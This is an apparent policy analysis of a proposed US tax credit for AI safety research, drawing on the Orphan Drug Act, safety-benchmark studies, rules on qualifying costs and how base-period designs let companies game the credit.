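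A fine for accidents raises *b*, while a subsidy to the agencies lowers λ. Only the ratio of *b* to λ affects the target, so a 25 percent subsidy improves safety as much as a fine that raises *b* by a third. If β is 1, either measure raises the target by about 15 percent. But the subsidy increases profits at the government's expense, while the fine reduces profits and could discourage businesses from using AI.

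The regulator can also set a minimum safety level and enforce it through audits.

| Measure | Total safety training | Profit | Adoption of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for the agencies | Rises if the minimum is above their target | Industry profit may rise or fall; a very strict minimum lowers it | Agencies may stop using AI if the minimum is too strict |
| Minimum for the provider | Rises only if the provider's training goes beyond the agencies' target | Industry profit can rise under a moderate minimum | The provider may leave the market if the minimum is too strict |
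| Fines for accidents | Rises | Falls | May slow |
| Subsidy to the agencies | Rises while they do some training themselves | Rises | Higher profits make adoption more attractive |
| Subsidy to the provider | Rises only if the agencies do no training themselves | Rises | Higher profits make adoption more attractive |

The last row matters for the American proposals because AI developers are in the provider's position. As long as the agencies still do some training of their own, a subsidy to the provider adds nothing to the total, because the agencies cut back by as much as the provider's extra work helps them. The subsidy may still save money, since the provider can do once what each agency would otherwise do separately. AI developers' customers presumably do very little to stop an AI model from helping to design a virus, so they would have less to cut back, but Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic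 risks.

The results also depend on perfect enforcement of both policies, meaning that audits always work and every subsidised dollar buys real safety training. Tsoy further assumes that the agencies are alike, that AI saves them too little money to drive any of them out of business, and that extra safety training never makes the model less useful. His main measure of welfare omits the harm that accidents do to consumers.

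The model also has only one provider, and the spending in it goes to safety training, such as collecting more examples. It therefore leaves out the main reason to subsidise research, which is that rival developers can copy the methods it discovers. This makes the model more informative about who pays for everyday safety work than about whether governments should fund research.

### The case for requiring safety work

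A chemical company pays to treat its own waste, and there is a good argument that an AI developer should likewise pay to make its product safe. The developer would pass some of the cost on to its customers. In Tsoy's model, shifting existing liability from the agencies to the provider leaves safety unchanged because the provider raises its access fees. Even so, charging the people who use a risky product seems fairer than charging taxpayers.

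A requirement is also cheaper for the government. Suppose it wants the developer that already spends $40 million a year on safety research to spend $50 million. If the credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation applied to all of a company's qualifying spending, the government would pay $12.5 million to get $10 million of extra research, and the developer could still decline the offer. With a legal minimum of $50 million, the government would pay only for enforcement.

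Competition strengthens the case for a legal requirement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Armstrong and colleagues showing how the value of being first can weaken a company's incentive to be careful. A research subsidy may be too small to outweigh that reward. If every competitor must meet the same rule, a developer loses less by being careful. A requirement can also cover safeguards that are too expensive for developers to adopt voluntarily.

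The hard part of designing a legal requirement is deciding what to require. A minimum level of spending is easy to write into law, but a developer that saw no value in the research could meet it with the cheapest work that qualified. A standard for the finished system would avoid this problem if regulators had a reliable test. However, Arbel points to studies in which scores on safety benchmarks closely track a model's general ability, so a developer might pass just by building a more capable model. Regulators also cannot order anyone to discover a new method.

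Arbel's first argument for subsidies is that they are easier to pass than regulation. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated AI as a race with China and called for fewer rules. A tax credit imposes no compliance costs, and senators can support it without arguing for restrictions on American companies. But there is little evidence for this argument so far, since Congress has passed no safety credit and its leading bills on advanced AI would impose requirements.

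Arbel's stronger argument is that research paid for now could produce the tests and methods that later rules will depend on. Courts could also use them, because once careful developers adopt a practice, a judge can treat it as part of the reasonable care that negligence law requires. His example is the three-point seat belt, which Volvo made standard in 1959, nine years before federal law required seat belts in new cars.

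Seat belts show that a rule is easier to write once a proven device exists. They are weaker evidence for a subsidy, since Arbel credits Volvo's commercial judgment and mentions no public money. Ford had offered belts for $9 in 1956 and gained little, which suggests that a law was necessary to get them into every car. For AI, a requirement makes sense where a good safeguard already exists, because it costs the public less than a subsidy and applies to developers who would ignore one. The government has a better reason to pay for research when nobody knows what to require, provided that regulators and other developers can see the results.

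Arbel also argues that subsidies "foreclose nothing", because a government that adopts them can still use any other policy. That is legally true, though legislators who have passed a credit may feel less urgency about passing a rule. If they later require the same work, the government could be paying developers to obey the law. Congress could prevent that by excluding from the credit any research that another law requires.

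## The closest precedent: the US tax credit for rare-disease drugs

Congress has used a tax credit before to steer private research toward a neglected field. The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 gives drug companies a credit for part of the cost of testing treatments for rare diseases, and Eyal-Cohen and Arbel model their AI safety credit on it. Developing a drug costs about as much for a few thousand patients as for a few million, so companies had concentrated on common diseases. In the decade before the act, they brought only ten drugs for rare diseases to market. They also left some promising compounds untested because they couldn't patent them or expected too few sales.

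### How a drug qualifies

In 1983 Congress defined a rare disease as one for which a company could not reasonably expect to recover a drug's cost from American sales. This was difficult and expensive to prove, and companies did little in response. In 1984 Congress added a simpler test, which a disease meets if fewer than 200,000 Americans have it. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) cites a government inspector's report that called the number arbitrary and traced it to estimates for narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis. But companies could prove that a disease met the new test. A safety credit limited to research that would not pay for itself would probably fail in the same way as the original definition.

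The company applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describing the drug and giving evidence of how many people have the disease. If the FDA agrees, it designates the drug, and the company can start claiming the credit. The FDA designated 476 potential products in 2017, a record at the time.

The credit covers trials on people, but not laboratory work or animal tests. It excludes costs funded by a grant and counts payments to outside contractors in full, whereas the general research credit normally counts 65 percent of those payments, according to the copy of the statute in CustomsMobile's *Clinical testing expenses for certain drugs for rare diseases or conditions*. Some costs qualify for both credits, as the U.S. Tax Court (2023) noted in a case about the drug company United Therapeutics, but a company cannot claim both for the same cost.

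The credit was 50 percent of trial costs until Congress halved it in the 2017 tax overhaul. The same law cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent, which made deducting the remaining costs less valuable. A $1 million trial used to cost a profitable company $325,000 after tax. It now costs $592,500, and $1 million of safety research would cost the same under a 25 percent credit. There seems to be no study of whether companies ran fewer trials as a result.

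The act also gave companies seven years of market exclusivity. During that time, the FDA may not approve a competitor's version of the drug for the same disease. Exclusivity at first applied only to drugs without a patent, but Congress extended it to all designated drugs in 1985.

### How much research the act produced

In *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, the economist Wesley Yin (2008) found that the law led to a large and lasting increase in clinical trials for the more common rare diseases, but only a limited increase for the rarest. An earlier draft, *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization* (Yin, 2006), gives the method and numbers in detail.

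Yin used trade publications to count the new trials from 1981 to 1994 for each of 1,177 uncommon diseases on a patient organisation's list. Of these, 1,023 were rare enough to qualify throughout, and 148 were always above the limit, either slightly or well above it. A general boom in drug research should have increased trials for both groups, so Yin attributed the extra growth for rare diseases to the act.

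On this measure, companies started 68 percent more trials for rare diseases than they would have without the act. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 180 percent. Yin also had data for only three years before the 1984 change, and rare-disease trials were already increasing in those years, from 7 to 16.

Before-and-after counts exaggerate the credit's effect. Arbel points to the hundreds of orphan drugs the FDA has approved since 1983, but research on other diseases was growing too. In Yin's comparison group, new trials rose from 24 in 1983 to 91 in 1994 without the credit.

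The draft's estimates also show how the response changed over time:

| Americans with the disease | Diseases on the list | Increase in new trials, first three years | Next three years | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | 1,014 | 167% | 41% | 40% |
| 100,000 to 200,000 | 9 | 350% | 211% | 221% |

For the rarest diseases, companies seem to have tested existing compounds and then largely stopped. The later increases of 41 and 40 percent are small enough to be chance. The response lasted for the nine more common diseases, which account for about 36 of the 154 extra trials that Yin attributes to the act among the listed rare diseases. But nine is a small group, and Yin could not rule out that both groups responded equally.

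Yin attributes the pattern to market size. A credit makes a trial cheaper but doesn't increase sales, so it helps most with drugs that were already close to profitable. Only 226 of the 1,023 rare diseases had a new trial in the eleven years after the change. A safety credit would probably also help most with research that is already close to profitable.

### Turning common diseases into rare ones

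A company can also qualify by defining a small group of patients within a common disease. Yin's example is Spheramine, which the FDA designated for late-stage Parkinson's disease. Fewer than 200,000 Americans have Parkinson's at that stage. If the FDA approved such a drug, doctors could also prescribe it to other Parkinson's patients. Yin does not show that the maker, Titan, was planning on this.

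Some subgroups are medically real, and a drug designed for one of them may be what the law was meant to encourage. Yin looked for signs that companies were defining subgroups to get the credit. Six diseases, including multiple sclerosis, grew past 200,000 patients during the study period and no longer qualified. New trials for these diseases then fell by about 30 percent, while trials for qualifying subgroups nearly quadrupled, although the second estimate is based on only three of the diseases. Doctors also prescribed drugs approved for a subgroup of a common disease about 3.2 times as often as other orphan drugs, adjusting for the number of patients in the approved group.

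In the draft, Yin attributes about 269 extra trials to the act and estimates that 67 of them, or 25 percent, were for artificially narrow groups. At least 28 of the 67 would have happened anyway under a broader description.

The published version, *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine* (Yin, 2009), gives different figures. Drugs for subgroups of common diseases made up half of the total response, and companies would have done 10 percent of that work without the act, so about 5 percent of the apparent response was not new research. Yin calls the inefficiency modest, but much of the money went to drugs with a larger market than Congress had in mind.

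### Cost and windfalls

In 2006 Yin reported a federal forecast that the credit would cost nearly $1 billion over the next ten years. According to Bagley and colleagues, the Treasury estimated that it cost $2.3 billion in 2017 alone, the last year of the 50 percent rate. At today's 25 percent rate, the same trials would cost the government about $1.15 billion a year, and the actual cost is probably higher if spending on trials has continued to grow.

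The main criticism is that much of this money goes to companies for drugs they would have developed anyway. In 2015 the median orphan drug cost nearly $100,000 a year per patient, almost 20 times the median for other drugs. At such prices a small market can be very profitable. *The US Orphan Drug Act*, a review of the law's commercial use, found that at least 9 percent of orphan drugs had become blockbusters, which usually means sales of $1 billion a year.

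Humira, an arthritis drug that was the best-selling medicine in the United States in 2017, shows how hard it is to identify a windfall. Its maker, AbbVie, obtained four orphan approvals for it after the FDA had approved it for a common disease. Bagley and colleagues examined insurance claims to see whether each approval changed how doctors used the drug. Spending on children with arthritis or Crohn's disease barely changed after the approvals for those uses, perhaps because doctors were already prescribing it. But after the approval for hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease, the share of Humira's sales that went to patients with that condition rose from about 1 percent to 3.5 percent. Doctors seem to have learned something from the skin disease trials, although AbbVie might have run them without a subsidy.

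Bagley and colleagues suggest that the government take back the credit if a drug earns more than its maker forecast. Japan already makes companies repay research subsidies once a drug's annual sales pass 100 million yen. Eyal, who is named as Eyal-Cohen on the AI proposal, lists "Clawing Back the Orphan Drug Windfall", with S. Shine Tu, as work in progress on her CV.

The AI proposal would also take back tax benefits, but from developers whose systems proved unsafe rather than those that made too much money. A repayment rule based on sales would be difficult to apply to safety research because a method for making a chatbot more honest is one of many things that go into a product and, unlike a drug, has no sales figures of its own.

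### Whether the comparison holds for AI

Arbel argues that the orphan drug credit solved "an allocation problem." Drug companies were already rich, and the credit changed where they spent their next dollar. He expects a safety credit to have the same effect on AI developers.

Yin's results support this part of the argument, and one weakness of the study matters less for AI. Yin's method would overstate the amount of new research if companies simply moved money from somewhat more common diseases to rare ones. For AI safety, moving money from capability research would be a success. However, Yin did not test whether rich companies responded more or less than others. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of the policy, says most pharmaceutical companies were still reluctant to invest after the act passed.

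The bigger problem is that Yin measured the effect of the whole law, including exclusivity. Arno, Bonuck and Davis (1995), in *Rare Diseases Drug Development and AIDS*, call exclusivity the act's "most powerful incentive". Yin leaves it out of the analysis, arguing that most orphan drugs had patents, which give broader protection. But a study cited by Bagley and colleagues found that exclusivity outlasted every patent for half of the orphan drugs approved from 1985 to 1994, which covers most of the period Yin studied. Exclusivity was probably valuable to the makers of those drugs.

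The timing offers some evidence that exclusivity did not cause all of the increase in trials. New trials for rare diseases rose from 16 in 1983 to 38 in 1984, while those in the comparison group fell slightly. Congress did not extend exclusivity to patented drugs until 1985. The credit and the simpler definition may therefore have had a considerable effect, although exclusivity was already available for unpatented drugs, including some that companies had shelved.

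A safety credit would have no such protection. Exclusivity would defeat much of the credit's purpose, because the public gains most when every developer copies a good safety method. Arbel suggests a patent-based compromise in which the inventor would have to license a safety method to everyone on fair terms and at a modest price. The inventor would earn some income from competitors without shutting them out, but this policy would be separate from the credit.

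The credit rate was also higher in the years Yin studied. The 68 percent increase came from a 50 percent credit combined with exclusivity, so it is a poor forecast for a 25 percent credit alone. With an increase that large, the developer that spends $40 million a year on safety research would spend about $67 million.

Rare-disease research is also much easier to identify than AI safety research. The FDA can check a patient count against medical studies, and a clinical trial is a separate project with its own budget. Safety research often overlaps with capability research. An AI agency could also designate projects in advance, but it would have no numerical threshold like the 200,000-patient limit to apply.

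A drug company also loses sales if it defines its market too narrowly, because it may not advertise the drug for unapproved uses. Yin argues that this discourages companies from subdividing very common diseases, where the lost sales would be worth more than the credit. An AI developer that labeled a capability project as safety research could still use the results in any product and advertise them freely, so AI developers would be more tempted to stretch the definition than drug companies were.

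Finally, drug research has a clear endpoint in FDA approval, which shows that a treatment works well enough to sell and lets outsiders count the treatments the subsidy helped produce. Safety research has no equivalent. Narotzki reports that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel acknowledged this in their draft, but argued that waiting for perfect measures would only favor capability research. They would start with broad kinds of spending that an auditor can verify, and refine the list as the field matures. This is a reasonable way to begin, but an auditor could confirm that a company spent, say, $40 million on interpretability without learning whether anyone understands the model better.

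## Deciding which research and which costs qualify

A tax credit for AI safety research needs a legal definition of that research and rules for which costs qualify. The definition is hard to write because one experiment can make a model both safer and more useful. The cost rules are also hard to write, because the existing research credit is poorly suited to computing power, which is often a large share of the cost.

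### Where safety and capability research overlap

Training on human feedback best shows how hard it is to separate safety research from commercial development. The 2017 method began as safety research and was later used in commercial chatbots. People comparing two answers tend to prefer ones that are honest and harmless, but also ones that are correct and well written, so a model trained on their choices improves in all these ways at once. A developer can separate some of the work by subject. Feedback on requests for poisons is mainly about safety and feedback on computer code mainly isn't, but much of the rest improves both safety and the commercial product.

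Interpretability research is usually further from a product. A team that learns which numbers inside a model lead it to lie may be able to detect when it lies. But the same technique might also show why the model makes arithmetic mistakes and help the developer correct them.

Staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack or helping to design a virus. The test doesn't make the model more capable, but to find the most that a model can do, testers have to give it good tools and instructions, which may also help it with ordinary work. Designing such a test is research, but running it on every new model soon becomes routine.

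### What safety benchmarks measure

A legislature could try to avoid these judgments by counting any research that raises a model's score on a safety benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. But *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that around half of the safety benchmarks it studied largely track general ability.

The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They combined each model's results into one capability score, using the weighting that captured the most variation between models (about 71 percent of it). They then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation can range from 100 percent, when the two rankings are identical, to −100 percent, when one reverses the other. For comparison, the correlation between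 two tests of general ability averaged 67.5 percent.

| What a high score means | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| People, or an AI judge trained to match them, prefer the model's answers (two benchmarks) | 62% and 79% |
| The model recognises everyday ethical norms | 82% |
| The model avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| The model resists jailbreaks, prompts that trick it into ignoring its safeguards (three kinds) | −28% to −43% |
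| The model doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| The model lacks knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −81% to −88% |

The usual benchmarks for training on human feedback are close to measures of capability. But more capable models have more dangerous knowledge, so they tend to score worse on safety benchmarks that test for it, and a developer is unlikely to improve that score by accident. Ren and colleagues did not study interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks.

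The models in that study are now several generations old, and later results are more mixed. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents. In one benchmark, a model reads records of an agent's actions and judges whether they are unsafe. Models' accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with their scores on a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records they correctly passed correlated at only 0.16. On the benchmark's headline score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

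Small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 with their first nine models, but it fell to 0.16 with 26. The exact figures from 26 models therefore also call for some caution.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined AI agents are to act dangerously and found almost no correlation with their ability (about 0.10). It measured ability with LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Ren and colleagues had used the same site, under its earlier name, as a benchmark for alignment.

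Even if scores on a safety benchmark correlate with general capability across many models, a developer could apply a new training method to one model and show that it became more truthful without becoming more capable. But a credit can't require a better score, because developers would then bear the full cost of research that fails. Benchmarks would be more useful when the government reviews, every few years, which kinds of research have improved safety separately from capability.

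### Five ways to draw the line

The choice of rule matters most for human feedback:

| Rule | Training on human feedback | Interpretability | Testing for dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad list of fields | Qualifies, even when the aim is a better product | Qualifies | Probably qualifies, routine tests included |
| Narrow list of fields | Fails, including early safety work | Qualifies, even when the aim is a better product | Qualifies, routine tests included unless the list excludes them |
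| Main purpose | Depends on the records of each project | Usually qualifies | Qualifies |
| No commercial reason to do it | The 2017 work might qualify, but most later work fails | Qualifies until it has a use in products | Fails if the company would have tested anyway |
| Advance approval by experts | Experts can approve the safety experiments alone | Qualifies, though unusual ideas may be refused | New tests qualify and repeat runs don't |

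Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a broad list of eight areas. It describes alignment as "approaches to ensuring AI systems align with human values", which would cover nearly all training on human feedback. The list doesn't mention tests for dangerous abilities, but these would presumably count as risk management. A broad list is easy to apply and leaves out little that matters, but the government would pay for a great deal of product development.

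A narrow list of qualifying research might include interpretability, new tests for dangerous abilities, defences against jailbreaks and ways to detect deception. It would exclude research on human feedback. That exclusion is sensible now but would have been a mistake in 2017. Ren and colleagues argue that the right problems to work on change as models grow, because larger models solve some problems and make others worse. Congress would therefore do better to have a technical body revise the list every year rather than write it into the statute.

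A main-purpose test could distinguish the 2017 experiments from a company's work to make its chatbot more popular. Similarly, the existing research credit requires that at least 80 percent of the research on a product, usually measured by cost, consist of experiments aimed at making it work better. The weakness of a purpose test is that the company writes most of the evidence. Ren and colleagues observe that people often accept work as safety research because a safety team did it, and that grant applicants have reason to describe capability work as safety research.

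An auditor should give little weight to the team's name when judging whether safety was the main purpose of the research. A plan dated before the experiment and a record of what the staff measured would be better evidence. If the staff measured only whether customers liked the model's answers, safety was probably not the main purpose.

A rule that excludes work the company would have done anyway for commercial reasons fits the economic argument for a subsidy most closely. But nobody can observe what a company would have done, and a similar test for rare-disease drugs proved too hard to meet. The rule would also deny the subsidy to a company that has tested its models for years, because it would obviously have continued, while letting a careless competitor claim for its first tests.

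Under advance approval, experts would judge each project before it began, much as the FDA designates orphan drugs. They could approve an experiment that teaches a model to refuse questions about viruses and reject an experiment on the model's writing style. Companies would have to wait for a decision and reveal work on unreleased models, and the experts might prefer familiar ideas. Congress could reduce the delay by making approval optional. A company could then either seek approval first, to be certain of the credit, or start immediately and risk losing it in an audit.

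The most workable approach is probably a short list of qualifying research that a technical body revises. Listed work that also improves products would have to pass a purpose test, and applicants could seek approval in doubtful cases. There would still be mistakes, mainly refusals of useful research that nobody had thought to list.

Arbel calls the difficulty of separating safety from capability the most serious objection to research subsidies. He answers that developers already have every reason to invest in capability, so devising elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational. That seems right about new spending, but a developer could also claim the credit for capability work it was already doing, just by describing it as safety research. At a 25 percent rate, the company would gain $197,500 for each $1 million it relabeled, after it reduced its deduction by the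 amount of the credit.

### Salaries and contractors

Once a project qualifies, salaries are the simplest cost. Under the existing credit, a company normally counts each employee's pay in proportion to the time spent on qualifying research, according to the IRS's *§1.41-2. Qualified research expenses*. If that proportion reaches 80 percent, the company may count the whole salary. For a researcher who earns $500,000, a company could count $375,000 at 75 percent, but the full $500,000 at 80 percent. With a 25 percent credit rate, those extra five percentage points would be worth $31,250, so a safety credit would be harder to abuse if it always used the actual proportion.

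Direct supervisors of the research count, as do people who directly support it, such as a clerk who compiles the data, but senior managers, accountants and payroll staff don't. Similar rules would work for a safety team, though engineers who maintain computing systems for the whole company would have to record how much time they spent on safety projects.

A company can count the usual 65 percent of its payments to contractors, but only if it signs the agreement before the work starts, has a right to the results and pays even if the research fails. If a developer hired an outside team for $1 million to attack its model, $650,000 would count. Rewards for members of the public who find a jailbreak probably wouldn't count, because the developer pays only for success.

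The 65 percent limit would favor a developer's own staff over outsiders. That seems undesirable for safety research, since outside testers have less reason to overlook a problem. Congress could count outside testers' fees in full, as it does for clinical trials of orphan drugs.

### Rented and owned computing power

The original research credit covered the rent on any equipment used in research. In 1986 Congress limited this to computers, which were then so expensive that small businesses often couldn't buy them, according to The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot*. The Treasury added three conditions in 1989 and has not revised them since:

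- someone other than the company owns and operates the computer
- the computer is not on the company's premises
- the company is not the computer's primary user

These conditions suited mainframes shared by many customers, but they are hard to apply to cloud computing because the rules define neither "computer" nor "primary user". Suppose that a computer's primary user is whoever accounts for more than half of its use, and that a developer reserves 1,000 of a data centre's 100,000 chips. If each chip is a computer, the developer is the primary user and can't count the rent. It can count the rent if the whole data centre is one computer, because it then uses only 1 percent of that computer.

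In June 2026, OpenAI asked the Treasury to modernise the R&D credit rule on rented computers. Andrew Leahey, a law professor, supports the request in *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026). He says the Treasury wanted to stop companies from renting their own computers back to themselves, whereas an AI developer may reserve chips for security or speed. He proposes a presumption that rent qualifies if the provider owns, runs and maintains the equipment elsewhere. Under his proposal, the IRS could still refuse the credit if the developer was the real owner, for example because it bore the loss as the chips fell in value.

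A developer that owns its chips is worse off because the cost of equipment generally doesn't qualify, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nor does depreciation, the part of that cost that a company deducts each year, according to the IRS. Meta nonetheless saved $6 billion in tax by treating AI data centres as experimental (Collins, 2026, *Meta shaved $6 billion off its tax bill with 'experimental' data centers*). Electricity might qualify, since the rules exclude ordinary power for a building but allow extra electricity for unusually demanding research equipment, such as lasers.

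If a safety credit copied these rules, two developers could do the same research and receive very different amounts. Suppose the developer that spends $40 million a year on safety research pays $28 million in salaries, all of which qualify, and $12 million for computing power. A 25 percent credit would be worth $10 million if the computing counted and $7 million if it didn't. If the two amounts were reversed, excluding computing would reduce the credit from $10 million to $3 million.

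Excluding computing power from qualifying costs would also encourage developers to compete for scarce specialists when they might get better results by running more experiments. A fairer rule would count computing power whether developers own or rent the chips. The Treasury could set a standard hourly cost for chips they own, though it would have to update it often as prices changed.

### Dividing the cost of a training run

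Suppose the developer also trains its next model, using $10 million of rented computing power. General training takes $7 million and has no particular safety aim. Training on human feedback takes $2 million and makes the model both better behaved and more useful. The remaining $1 million pays for experiments that compare several ways of making the model resist manipulation. The qualifying cost depends on how the rules treat the shared work:

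| Method | Qualifying cost | Credit at 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the whole run by its main purpose | $0 | $0 |
| Count only the safety experiments | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Divide the human feedback cost 1 to 7, like the other costs | $1.25 million | $312,500 |
| Divide the human feedback cost equally | $2 million | $500,000 |
| Count everything with a safety aim | $3 million | $750,000 |
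| Count the whole run, because the experiments needed the model | $10 million | $2.5 million |

Counting only the costs added for safety best fits the subsidy's purpose, since the developer would have paid the rest anyway. In this example, those costs are the $1 million of experiments. If the developer had also spent an extra $500,000 on feedback about dangerous requests, that should count too. A training run done only for safety research, such as training a model with a hidden goal for other researchers to find, would count in full.

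The existing credit has a "shrinking-back rule" for picking out the part that qualifies. A company whose whole product fails the tests applies them to smaller and smaller parts until one passes. In an example from the regulation in the eCFR, a company installs business software, which is mostly routine, but also tests several new algorithms to keep the old and new systems synchronised. Only the synchronisation work qualifies. By the same reasoning, the training run would fail as a whole but the experiments on manipulation would pass.

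The 80 percent rule for whole products would be less suitable for a safety credit. If 80 percent of a $10 million project was safety research, the company could count the whole project, and the credit would subsidize $2 million of capability research that Congress meant to exclude. The rule does little harm in the existing credit because the remainder must still be research that meets the credit's other tests.

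To check any of these divisions, an auditor needs records of what each computing job was for. *Section G Retires the Year-End R&D Credit Study* (Hehle, 2026) reports that companies will have to list research costs separately for each product or process on their returns for 2026. That may not help auditors much, because a company could report an entire AI model as one product. Even Anthropic's own estimate of its computing power for safety relied on best-effort labels. Developers that wanted a safety credit would have to label jobs when they started them, because labels added at tax time would be too easy to adjust.

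### Who should decide

The IRS already checks research costs, but it has little reason to know whether an interpretability experiment is worthwhile or even real. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes allowing the IRS to consult other agencies, but not requiring it to. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025), an early draft of Arbel's article with Eyal-Cohen, proposes that the IRS draw on its experience with research claims, require detailed safety documents and use industry benchmarks. The documents would help, but the benchmarks are a poor guide unless the IRS knows which of them merely track a model's general ability.

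The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office within NIST, is better placed to judge the research. It would need only about nine full-time reviewers if 20 developers each submitted 50 projects a year and each project took a specialist two days. Developers who share information with CAISI voluntarily might share less if it could also reject their tax claims. Assigning separate staff to the two jobs might reduce that problem.

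Private certifiers could expand faster than a government office and might pay enough to attract specialists. But a company that chooses and pays its own certifier will tend to choose a lenient one. The government could avoid this by assigning certifiers and collecting the fees itself.

The simplest arrangement would be for CAISI to maintain the list and rule on doubtful projects, while the IRS checked projects' costs. US tax law already relies on another agency's technical judgment. If the Patent and Trademark Office grants a company a patent, the IRS must accept that the company was seeking technological information to resolve a real uncertainty. The company still has to pass the credit's other tests and prove its costs.

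## Rewarding only extra spending

A developer may have done even clearly qualifying research without a subsidy. Suppose the developer that spends $40 million a year would keep spending that much without a credit, but would spend $44 million with a 25 percent credit. A credit on all its spending costs the government $11 million, and $10 million of that pays for work the developer would have done anyway. If the credit applies only to spending above $40 million, the government pays $1 million and the developer has the same incentive to do the extra work. GAO's *Tax Policy* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, makes this argument about the general research credit.

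The amount a company must exceed is called the base. Ideally it would equal what the company would have spent anyway, but legislators can't know that figure. If they set the base at $36 million, the developer collects $1 million for spending it would have done anyway, but still earns 25 cents on each extra dollar. If they set it at $42.4 million, the developer earns only $400,000 on its extra $4 million. At $48 million it earns nothing, so the credit gives it no incentive to spend the extra $4 million.

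Legislatures usually estimate the base from the company's own past spending, but research done this year then raises the base in later years.

### What one more dollar earns

Under a 25 percent credit on the increase over last year's spending, a developer that spends one more dollar this year earns 25 cents. But that dollar also raises next year's base, which cuts next year's credit by 25 cents, so the developer gains only the use of 25 cents for a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, 25 cents next year is worth 22.7 cents today. The extra dollar therefore earns 2.3 cents over all years, a marginal rate of 2.3 percent.

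The same reasoning works for any base that is a weighted sum of past spending. Let *c* be the credit rate, *r* the discount rate, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ the weights on spending one, two and three years ago:

- credit = *c* × (this year's spending − base)
- base = *w*₁ × last year's spending + *w*₂ × the year before's + *w*₃ × the year before that's
- marginal rate = *c* × [1 − *w*₁/(1 + *r*) − *w*₂/(1 + *r*)² − *w*₃/(1 + *r*)³]

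The alternative simplified credit is 14 percent of spending above a base, which is half the average spending of the previous three years. An extra dollar spent this year therefore raises the base by a sixth of a dollar in each of the next three years. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the discount factors for those years are 0.909, 0.826 and 0.751, which add up to 2.487. A sixth of that is 0.414, so the marginal rate is 14 × (1 − 0.414), or 8.2 percent.

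The Congressional Research Service uses a discount rate of 6.82 percent and gets about 8 percent for the simplified credit. Its average across both versions of the credit, 8.2 percent, matches the result here by coincidence. GAO ignored discounting, so it found that the later losses cancel exactly half of the benefit.

These rates leave out the deduction that a company gives up when it claims a credit. Counting that lost deduction would lower each rate by about a fifth. The rates also assume that the company exceeds its base every year and owes enough tax to use the credit. A company that expects to spend too little to earn the credit in later years keeps the whole 14 cents, because it has no future credit to lose. But GAO points out that a company that is below its base this year and expects to exceed it later earns nothing on an extra dollar now and still loses future credit. Under the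 simplified credit it would lose 5.8 cents, so the credit would discourage research that year.

### Paying for everything once last year's total is passed

Under the memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a company must spend more than it did the year before to qualify for the credit, but Haykel's example applies the 25 percent rate to everything the company spends. On these terms, the credit would mostly subsidise existing research, although Haykel argues that the requirement makes it reward new investment instead.

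If the developer spent $40 million last year and spends $39.9 million this year, it gets nothing. If it spends $40.1 million, it gets just over $10 million, even though its research spending grew by only $100,000. A developer that raises its budget slightly every year would collect almost exactly what it would get from a credit with no base.

The incentive is far too strong just below the threshold. A developer that had planned to spend $31 million could spend another $9.1 million on useless experiments, or relabel that much of its other costs, and still come out $900,000 ahead before other taxes. It would gain this way if it had planned to spend anything above $30 million.

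The rule also penalizes large one-off projects. Suppose the developer spent $40 million last year and plans to spend $45 million this year and $45.1 million next year, which would earn it $22.5 million in credits over the two years. If it adds a $15 million experiment and does the whole experiment this year, it spends $60 million and earns $15 million in credits, but next year's $45.1 million falls short of the new threshold and earns nothing. The extra $15 million of research therefore reduces its credits by $7.5 million.

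It could avoid the loss by splitting the experiment evenly between the two years. It would then spend $52.5 million and $52.6 million and earn $26.3 million. Splitting the work may be a poor way to run an experiment, especially if other researchers are waiting for the result.

If the memo instead means that only the increase earns the credit, the threshold does no harm, because a company that exceeds it by $100,000 earns only $25,000. But the marginal rate would then be 2.3 percent, a very weak incentive for a credit with a headline rate of 25 percent.

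### Moving spending between years

A company that spends less than its base gets no credit, but it doesn't have to pay anything back. It can therefore gain by bunching its spending into alternate years. The table compares a developer that spends a steady $50 million a year with one that alternates between $80 million and $20 million, so both spend $100 million every two years. Each credit has a 25 percent rate, and each developer has followed its pattern for several years.

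| Spending that earns the credit | Marginal rate, if above the base every year | Credit every two years, steady spending | Credit every two years, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spending | 25% | $25 million | $25 million |
| All spending, once it exceeds last year's | 25% | $0 | $20 million |
| The increase over last year | 2.3% | $0 | $15 million |
| Spending above the three-year average | 4.3% | $0 | $10 million |
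| Spending above half the three-year average | 14.6% | $12.5 million | $15 million |
| Spending above a fixed $40 million | 25% | $5 million | $10 million |

Under the rule in Haykel's example, the alternating developer gets $20 million in every year of high spending and the steady one never gets anything, although they do the same amount of research. Even a fixed base rewards companies for bunching their spending if the base is close to what they usually spend. A base of half the three-year average rewards bunching much less, because a steady company's spending is always well above it.

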